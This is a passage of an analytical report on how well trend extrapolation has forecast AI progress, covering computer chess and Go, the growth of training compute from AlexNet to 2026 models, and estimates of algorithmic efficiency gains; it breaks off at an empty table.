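In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, though other accounts give 2000. He considered how many moves ahead a program must look to play at that level, then projected the growth in computing power forward to when machines could look that far.

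Extending the ratings directly gives much the same answer. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, rated the best program of 1956 at 800, and Grace's report gives about 2,000 for the best program of 1980, a gain of 50 points a year. Garry Kasparov, the champion in the 1990s, had a rating of about 2,800. At that pace, programs would gain the remaining 800 points in 16 years and match him in 1996. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated a slower gain of roughly 40 points a year since 1960, which would move that date to 2000.

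IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) recounts. Kurzweil's predicted date was one to three years too late, depending on which account of his forecast is right.

Predictions made without a trend did worse. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years (Norvig 2011, *The Machine Age*). Starting from a rating of around 800, programs would have had to gain almost 200 points a year, about four times the rate they went on to achieve. Simon had no series of ratings from which to estimate that rate. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won, and a trend line would have supported his bet. A gain of 50 points a year from 1956 would have put the best program at about 1,400 in 1968, almost 20 years away from Levy's later rating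 of 2,380. The computer Deep Thought beat him in 1989.

The date of the chess forecast also depended on which computer the forecaster had in mind. Moravec estimated in a 1998 paper that Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, 6,000 times the 500 MIPS he gave for the machines most AI researchers were using. A program on an ordinary PC didn't beat a reigning world champion in a match until 2006, when Deep Fritz did. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the strength of PC programs would therefore have put Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov nine years too late.

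The win also meant less for AI than many people had expected. They had taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess. The trend was a good guide to when computers would win at chess, but it didn't help predict when they would do other things well.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. One stone makes up for about one amateur grade. Grades run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward, with a separate dan scale for professionals. To put every result on one scale, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a top professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur and a handicap of *n* stones as worth *n* − ½ grades.

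Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but less smoothly than in chess. In the Ing Challenge, a contest against strong young players, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change in another three years. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped, according to computer-go.info, because Go has too many possible moves for chess-style search. Then programmers adopted a method that judges a position by playing out many games from it, partly at random, and focusing on the moves that do best. This method could benefit from extra computing power, and from 2009 to 2013 the program Zen19 gained close to one dan a year on a Go server.

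In 2013 and again in 2014, the program Crazy Stone beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap. On the scale above, that puts it at about 5.5 dan, or 3.5 stones short of the best humans. If programs improved by one stone a year, they would match the best humans in about September 2017. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and got a date of about 2015. Progress then slowed, so a line fitted only to the years just before 2015 would have given a much later date.

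Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that beating the best players would take perhaps another ten years. His guess implied that progress would slow to about a third of a stone a year. Other experts were more optimistic. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, said it would take five years at most. Nobody had surveyed experts systematically, so the common claim that experts thought Go was a decade away rests on a few remarks.

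AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, though Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. The Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) quoted a researcher who considered AlphaGo a bigger advance in AI methods than Deep Blue, but a smaller one in performance, because Deep Blue had beaten the best human chess player. Science News' *Year in review* (2016) reported that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

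### How many years ahead was AlphaGo?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such jumps by dividing the improvement since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed. It counts a jump of at least ten years as substantial. Chess had no jump that large between 1984 and 2018. The most notable was a four-year jump in 2008, when the Swedish list adopted faster computers and a stronger program took the lead at about the same time.

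The investigation's 21 case studies include chess but not Go. *Discontinuous Progress* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts had named Go as a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. The table applies the investigation's method to the ratings that DeepMind published in *Nature*. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone at 1,929 and treated 230 points as roughly one amateur grade. The second rate in the table, half a stone a year, represents the slower progress just before AlphaGo.

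| AlphaGo version | Grades above Crazy Stone | Years early at 1 stone a year | Years early at ½ stone a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015, one machine, 1 graphics processor | 1.1 | 1 | 2 |
| October 2015, one machine, 2 graphics processors | 3.5 | 4 | 7 |
| October 2015, one machine, 8 graphics processors | 4.2 | 4 | 8 |
| October 2015, many machines, 176 graphics processors | 5.3 | 5 | 11 |
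| March 2016 | 7.9 | 7 | 15 |

The answer ranges from 1 to 15 years. These figures probably overstate the jump, because they rest on games between programs. Adding 5.3 grades to Crazy Stone's 5.5 dan would have made AlphaGo an 11-dan player in October 2015, stronger than any human. A player that strong should not have lost two of five games, even fast ones, to Fan Hui, whose professional rank of 2 dan corresponds to a little under 7 dan on the amateur scale.

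Results against people suggest a smaller departure. A line rising one stone a year from Crazy Stone's level in March 2014 reaches 7 dan in September 2015, so AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was roughly on trend. Its win over Lee Sedol came about a year and a half earlier than that line predicts, but about a year later than Yamashita's 2011 forecast. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates top human-level play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The 2014 line gives the same year. AlphaGo broke with the slow progress of the few years before it, but the thirty-year trend was more accurate than Coulom's guess.

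### Method, hardware and money

Chess programs used the same basic method for decades, and with it, extra speed raised their ratings at a fairly steady rate. Moravec attributed the rise from 800 to over 2,700 partly to a few good ideas but mainly to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. If each extra level of search takes six times the work, that increase adds nine levels, so ratings rose about 210 points a level, close to what Thompson measured. A forecaster who knows what drives a performance trend and can measure how much each doubling adds has good reason to trust the trend as long as the doublings continue.

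Late in 2014 Go programmers began to use deep neural networks, which learn from examples to recognise promising moves. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly using such networks, briefly reached 7 dan on a Go server with far fewer resources than DeepMind had. The new method was therefore raising the level of play before the public had heard of AlphaGo. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who argued that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go. If he is right, forecasters can't infer smooth progress in performance from smooth progress in the underlying techniques.

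Yet a new method doesn't always break a trend, and neural networks didn't break the one in chess. Giraffe, a 2015 chess program that used deep learning, was rated only 2,412, about the level of programs from the late 1990s, according to *Performance Trends in AI* (2017). DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and in 2017 it was perhaps 100 points above the best traditional program, by Felten's figures, which is two years of ordinary progress. Traditional programs were already close to perfect play, so there was little room for a jump. In Go, the old method had stalled well below the best humans. A performance trend is less reliable when that happens, particularly if a method that works in neighbouring fields hasn't been tried yet.

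Hardware explains part of AlphaGo's lead. In earlier tests, doubling a Go program's computing power added about 100 rating points, with diminishing returns. At that rate, AlphaGo would have needed 12 doublings, or about 4,000 times the computing power, to get 1,200 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Going from one machine with 8 graphics processors to a network with 176 added only 250 points. Even with two graphics processors, AlphaGo was 3.5 grades ahead of Crazy Stone.

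But this comparison counts only the computers that played the games. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo's networks on a large set of human games and on self-play, using 50 graphics processors for about a month. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs, whereas DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people. Some programs in a November 2014 event ran on two-core laptops. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimated the total computing cost of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, at roughly $10 million to $30 million.

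The effects of money and method are hard to separate here, because the method needed a large amount of training before it could play at all. The trend of one stone a year mostly reflected what small teams could do with modest computers, so it gave no information about what would happen when a rich company took up the problem. In chess, large organisations had been building special machines since well before Deep Blue, so the trend already reflected their spending. Before extending a performance trend, a forecaster should check how much the developers were spending and whether someone could suddenly spend a thousand times more.

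## Computation used to train AI models

DeepMind's Go programs pulled ahead of others partly by using far more computation for training. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, would have produced only about sevenfold growth.

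OpenAI considered three drivers of AI progress (better algorithms, more data and more compute) and chose to track compute because it was the easiest to measure. It counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data centre, because it thought this was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

OpenAI said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop, and that with enough economic incentive it could continue for several more years before cost limited it. Unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, OpenAI set no threshold and predicted no date for human-level AI, so the forecast to check is its claim about growth.

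### Which models set the 3.4-month rate

The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom to DeepMind's self-taught Go program of 2017. OpenAI plotted well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute.

Those criteria left room for judgement. The chart includes DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, even though training it took about 1/200 of AlexNet's compute. OpenAI put the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on a separate list of important results that needed little compute. Training the Transformer in that paper took about 1/20,000 of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero.

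OpenAI had two ways of estimating a model's training compute. When a paper described the network fully, it counted the operations:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{multiply-adds per example} \times 2 \times 3 \times \text{examples} \times \text{passes through the data}$$

The factor of 2 is used because a multiply-add is two operations, and the factor of 3 accounts for running the network forwards and then working backwards through it to adjust its connections. When a paper gave too little detail for this calculation, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, then took about a third of the result, assuming that the chips did useful work at about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, both methods give about 5×10^17 FLOP. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, which is accurate enough for a series that grows 300,000-fold.

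Multiplying AlexNet's training computation by 300,000 gives about 1.5×10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. This increase is 18.2 doublings in the 61 months between September 2012 and October 2017, or one every 3.4 months, so the first and last models alone are enough to reproduce the published rate.

Growth between those two models was uneven. VGG, an image-recognition network from September 2014, used about 19 times as much compute as AlexNet, a doubling time of just under six months. From VGG to AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time was about 2.6 months. The steep slope came from the last few years of the series, when developers learned to train on many more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

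The result depends less on AlphaGo Zero than one might expect. If the series ended with Google's translation system of September 2016, the doubling time would be 3.5 months. But the estimate for that system is uncertain. Google had trained the production version on somewhere between 100 and 1,000 times as much data as the research version, with one pass instead of ten, which implies 10 to 100 times as much computation. OpenAI therefore multiplied its estimate for the research version by about 32, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The two ends of the range give doubling times of 3.1 and 4.0 months.

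OpenAI first published a doubling time of 3.5 months for the compute used in the largest training runs and later corrected it to 3.4 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the earlier figure. Over nine years, the correction nearly doubles the predicted compute of the largest run.

In 2019 OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that training computation had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, though the older estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The booms and busts in AI funding are barely visible in the data.

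### Slower estimates from more models

Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of training compute into three eras. Until about 2010, compute doubled roughly every 20 months. After that, it doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary models. From late 2015, a few companies also trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute, and these followed a separate trend, doubling every 9.9 months.

Neither of the two recent doubling times is close to 3.4 months. The separate line for large models explains most of the difference. OpenAI's series starts with an ordinary model, AlexNet, and ends with a much larger one, AlphaGo Zero, so a single line through both makes the gap between the two groups look like sustained faster growth. Compute that started at AlexNet's level and doubled every 5.7 months would have grown about 1,700-fold by October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about 180 times more than that.

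The trend also depends on which years are used to fit it. OpenAI's fit covers five years that happened to end just after the jump to very large training runs, while Sevilla and colleagues had four more years of data.

Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, later estimated that training compute was growing roughly 4x to 5x a year, doubling every five to six months. Stanford's 2025 AI Index gives a doubling time of about five months for notable models, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). Both rates are close to the 2022 rate for ordinary models and much faster than the 2022 rate for the largest ones.

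### Did the 2018 trend stop at once?

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's series and argued that growth had stalled soon after OpenAI published it. The largest training run of 2020 was for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and it used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, the compute used in the largest run would have grown about 550-fold in the two and a half years between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

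Lyzhov was right that OpenAI's trend line had failed, and it failed almost immediately. The claim that growth had "stalled" is harder to defend, because Lyzhov measured growth from the same exceptional model that had made OpenAI's slope so steep. From AlexNet to GPT-3, training compute grew about 450,000-fold, doubling every 4.9 months on average even with the flat stretch included.

Training computation that doubles every 9.9 months still grows 1,000-fold in about eight years, compared with about 20 years under Moore's law. At the rate OpenAI reported in 2018, it would take less than three years, so a forecaster who relied on that trend would have expected a 1,000-fold increase more than five years too early.

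### Extending the lines to 2026

The table extends each published rate to October 2026, first from AlphaGo Zero and then from AlexNet. The 9.9-month rate describes only large models from 2015 on, so it has no entry for AlexNet.

| Published rate | FLOP in 2026, from AlphaGo Zero | FLOP in 2026, from AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, doubling every 3.4 months | 5.5×10^32 | 4.6×10^32 |
| Epoch AI, 5x a year | 2.9×10^29 | 3.5×10^27 |
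| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models, 5.7 months | 7.6×10^28 | 4.2×10^26 |
| Epoch AI, 4x a year | 3.9×10^28 | 1.5×10^26 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models, 9.9 months | 2.9×10^26 | – |

There is no official figure to compare with these projections. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov uses a figure of 3×10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, a leading model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. He guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. Both figures are one commenter's guesses, but even an error of a factor of ten would matter little because the trend lines differ by a factor of a million.

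OpenAI's line comes out almost two million times too high. It reaches 3×10^26 in late 2020, shortly after GPT-3.

For the other rates, the starting point matters more than the slope. Growth of 4x a year gives a run about 130 times too large if the line starts from AlphaGo Zero, and half the guessed size if it starts from AlexNet. AlphaGo Zero was 180 times above the general trend, and a forecaster who started there and applied the general growth rate would have carried that gap forward for nine years. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite for technology costs, where starting from the latest data point worked better than starting from the fitted line. One company's decision to spend more can put the largest training run 180 times above its trend, but it rarely raises the price of a solar panel that far.

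Starting from AlphaGo Zero, a 9.9-month doubling time gives almost exactly the compute guessed for Fable 5. This is partly luck, because an unusually high starting point offsets an unusually slow growth rate. Starting from GPT-3, a more typical large model, the same growth rate gives about 5×10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the guess.

If Nesov's figure is right, training compute doubled about every 5.7 months from AlexNet to Fable 5, which is growth of 4.3x a year. Epoch AI's range therefore fits the whole period well, though it may not fit the last two years.

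### Anthropic's disclosure and the missing larger run

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared a scenario it had published a year earlier with what had happened since. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The estimate has "extremely wide uncertainty" because companies reveal too little about training for outsiders to rule out a larger run. If it is right, the largest run grew little or not at all in a year when Epoch AI's rate implied growth of 4x or 5x.

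On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which is mainly about a different measure, how well models predict text. But Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports. Many took considerably less, and public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text.

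Nesov's own estimates are an example of how outsiders get this wrong. He had estimated that training Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3×10^26 FLOP, based partly on what the models seemed to cost to run. After the disclosure he considered a figure about four times lower, which required changing his assumptions about the precision of the arithmetic, the amount of training text and how busy the chips were. If training compute grows 4x a year, a fourfold error shifts a date by one year.

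"Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov points out that Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5 could still be above 10^26. The statement also covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't establish the size of the world's largest run. It does show that a company could set records in 2026 with runs well below the sizes outsiders were assuming.

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in what models can do to fast algorithmic progress. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* gives an early example from Go, estimating that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute. Kaplan thinks that a developer working at full speed might stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (Synced).

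That would remove OpenAI's 2018 reason for choosing training compute as the measure. It also matters for the law, because California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms keep improving, a threshold based on training compute has to keep falling to cover models of the same ability.

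### Compute that the largest run leaves out

In 2018 a training run was a fairly clear unit. Developers trained a network once, from start to finish, and most of the work went into learning from data or from games. By 2026 it was hard to tell where one run ended and the next began. The AI Futures Project thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably all continue from the same base model, and Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. A forecaster can count each continuation as a small new run, which makes the trend look flat, or add it to everything that came before, which makes the trend rise.

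Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, is part of the reason. It can greatly improve a model without making the base model larger. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, yet it scored 137 on Anthropic's combined index of test results, while o3 scored 149. Adding reinforcement learning compute to a model's total helps only partly, because a FLOP used on practice problems may improve the model by a different amount than a FLOP used on reading text.

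The rate of improvement also changed without a matching jump in the size of training runs. On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from the companies' moves to large-scale reinforcement learning (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). If so, a forecaster who tracked only the size of the largest training run would have missed both moves.

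Models also use compute after training, and a reasoning model can do better by working on a problem for longer. According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), this has probably sped up the growth in general capabilities, mainly through long chains of written reasoning. Some recent models keep improving even when they use more compute on a task than they used on any task in training. Training compute alone doesn't determine how well such a model performs, because the result also depends on how much the user spends on each task.

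Then there are the experiments. Before a company trains a model for release, its researchers try out many ideas in smaller runs, and none of these appear in a chart of the largest ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

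where labour includes work done by AI. With the same labour, ten times as much research compute makes progress 2.8 times as fast, even if the company never trains a larger model. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy them more compute, and that counting this separately brings AI's share below half.

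Better algorithms come partly from experiments, and experiments need chips, so algorithms and compute are less separate than Kaplan's contrast suggests. Kaplan agrees that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A drop in the importance of the largest training run is therefore not evidence that compute as a whole matters less.

The total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If total capacity more than tripled in the year after GPT-4.5 while the largest training run stayed the same size, that run's share of the world's AI computing fell by about 70%.

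A better series would track how companies divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how much compute goes to serving customers, to safety work and to research on more capable models, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Anthropic has begun to report some of this, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures the public should be able to follow. Neither proposal has a long enough record to extrapolate from, whereas the series on the largest training runs goes back to 1959.

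## Gains in algorithmic efficiency

Kaplan's claim that algorithms drive most of AI's recent progress raises the question of how fast algorithms improve. To measure this, researchers fix a level of performance and find how much less compute later methods need to reach it. Suppose a 2012 program needs 10^18 FLOP of training to label 80% of a set of photographs correctly, and a 2016 program needs only 10^17. Algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold in four years, or about 1.8x a year. Many studies instead report how long it takes for the required compute to halve. If that takes *h* months, then

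$$\text{yearly gain} = 2^{12/h}$$

so halving every 12 months means 2x a year, and halving every 6 months means 4x.

### Old targets: logic problems and photographs

Grace's 2013 survey covered logic problems, chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. It found that the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. The rates of improvement varied widely. In competitions, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once improved by 5% to 15% a year, while some planning programs doubled in speed every year.

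Grace warned that people write about the problems where progress is fast. The logic programs seemed to improve much faster when someone picked the test problems afterwards, and the planning programs had attracted attention because they were improving. Her results are also hard to convert into compute saved on a fixed task. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes an attempt by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who read them as the compute needed halving every 13 to 36 months, or an efficiency gain of 1.3x to 1.9x a year.

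In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown directly measured how much less compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. To match it, a network had to include the right label among its first five guesses for 79.1% of the photographs it was tested on from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They retrained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one used to reach that target. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 1/22 as many passes through the photographs as AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times less compute. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

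The result depends on details of the comparison. AlexNet was already within 0.4% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain from 44x to 30x, or 1.6x a year. Hernandez and Brown also used a smoother training schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. If the schedule accounted for a fourfold boost, the yearly gain without it would have been 1.4x.

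Hernandez and Brown found faster gains in other areas. In translation, the Transformer matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 4x a year. Two months after training its program for the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained it with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be more than 15,000x. They treated this result separately because it came from one team over a very short period.

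"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" suggests that its main figure, a 44-fold drop in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, leaves out much of the progress. No program had reached that accuracy before AlexNet, so the figure doesn't include whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over older methods. Its guess is that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

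"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold by 2018. This figure is the product of OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in the compute used for the largest training runs and the 25-fold efficiency gain measured in the paper. Algorithms accounted for about a fifth of the total growth, counted in orders of magnitude.

### From images to text

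*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) also studied image recognition, but fitted a statistical model to published results. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.4x to 10x. Hernandez and Brown's 1.7x lies inside that interval, so the two studies don't clearly disagree. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a tool for forecasting transformative AI, started from the 2.5x figure and let users adjust it, in case progress towards transformative AI differs from progress in image recognition.

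Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted passages from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Their preferred formula was

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-at} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-bt}$$

where *L* is the prediction error, *N* the size of the model, *D* the amount of training text and *t* the time in years. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the data. The two exponential terms represent better methods: a later model performs as though it were larger and had read more text than it really had. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the two gains combine into one gain in effective compute.

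The compute required to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. Extended over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a 22,000-fold gain. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Larger training runs accounted for slightly under two-thirds of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude. But no pair of models in the data showed an efficiency gain of even 10,000x.

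The published conference version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time, equivalent to gains of 1.5x to 64x a year. The researcher Parker Whitfill has objected that the model assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

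### One dataset, several answers

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a single capability score computed from many tests. They assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{training compute}) + b$$

Here *k* is how much a model gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family shares its algorithms and data. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives an efficiency gain of about 6x a year.

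The division makes the result very sensitive to *k*. The Llama 2 family gives a *k* of 0.20 and a gain of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20x. The paper puts the overall range at 1x to 50x. The result also depends on the method. Estimating *k* from all models at once gives 2.7x or 3.5x, depending on which models count as the frontier. A simple regression gives 20x, and looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gives a median of 10x.

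That last method can give very misleading results over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million times a year.

Astral Codex Ten argues that Hernandez and Brown's figure was so low because matching AlexNet had become easy, and algorithms improve faster on hard tasks. The evidence for this is mixed. When Hernandez and Brown switched to the harder target of matching ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, the halving time hardly changed (17 months instead of 16). The direct comparisons by Ho and colleagues in 2025 give gains of 2x to 400x a year at different levels of capability, with some of the slowest gains at the highest levels. But those comparisons rest on too few models to refute the idea.

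The difference between images and text doesn't explain much. Similar statistical methods gave 2.5x for images and 2.8x for text.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Suppose instead that a new method is no better than the old one at 10^16 FLOP, but that its advantage doubles each time compute rises tenfold.

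| Training compute (FLOP) | Advantage of the new method |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1x (none) |
| 10^18 | 4x |
| 10^20 | 16x |
| 10^22 | 64x |

A researcher who tests both methods at 10^16 FLOP finds no gain and may drop the new one, even though a company training at 10^22 FLOP would save 98% of its compute by using it.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, the new method's advantage over the old one would grow by about 1.5x a year, even if nobody invented anything else. On a chart, one invention combined with growing compute would look like a steady supply of new algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this could have misled earlier studies.

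Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models to look for the effect. They compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. At the smallest scale, all the improvements they tested together raised efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7, which is too high because some improvements do the same job. Including other researchers' estimates for changes the paper didn't test brings the total to about 76x over eleven years, or 1.5x a year, far below 22,000x.

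However, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9x at the easiest target to 29x at a harder one and about 77x at the compute levels of 2017. Extending the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. This total is the product of three factors: 352x from the move to Transformers, 3.7x from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and only 2.6x from everything else. Like the move to Transformers, the better balance matters more in larger models.

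This accounts for most of the earlier estimate, but it relies on extrapolating from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP to the 2023 figure, which is for about 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues also note that few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap.

This result also makes forecasting harder, because the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. For example, a series of ever larger Transformers might all use "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency would grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

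### Better algorithms or better data

Better training data can also reduce the compute a model needs. Ho and colleagues' 2024 method can't separate this effect from that of better algorithms. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data account for most of the gains. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate with other models, often to teach specific skills.

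*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) tested this by combining public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year. Models were trained on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the joint gain is much smaller than the product of the separate gains, here 44x.

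The 12-to-3.7 split may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Much research on model design has also helped keep very large training runs from failing, which doesn't show up as a saving in a small run. This is part of the reason Patel and Han's result of 1.57x is below Ho and colleagues' estimate.

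Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but someone must have trained the larger model first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured this kind of catching up in models from 2023 to 2025, including the training that follows text prediction, and found gains of 16x to 60x a year. One commenter on LessWrong thought this an overestimate but agreed that 3x was too low for catching up. The figure is useful for predicting when smaller developers will match today's best models, but much less so for predicting when anyone will surpass them.

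### A million-fold rise in effective compute

Suppose a forecaster expects some event once effective compute has grown a million-fold. The table assumes training compute grows 4.1x a year and varies only the estimate of algorithmic efficiency. With no gain in efficiency, the wait would be 9.8 years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Years to a million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
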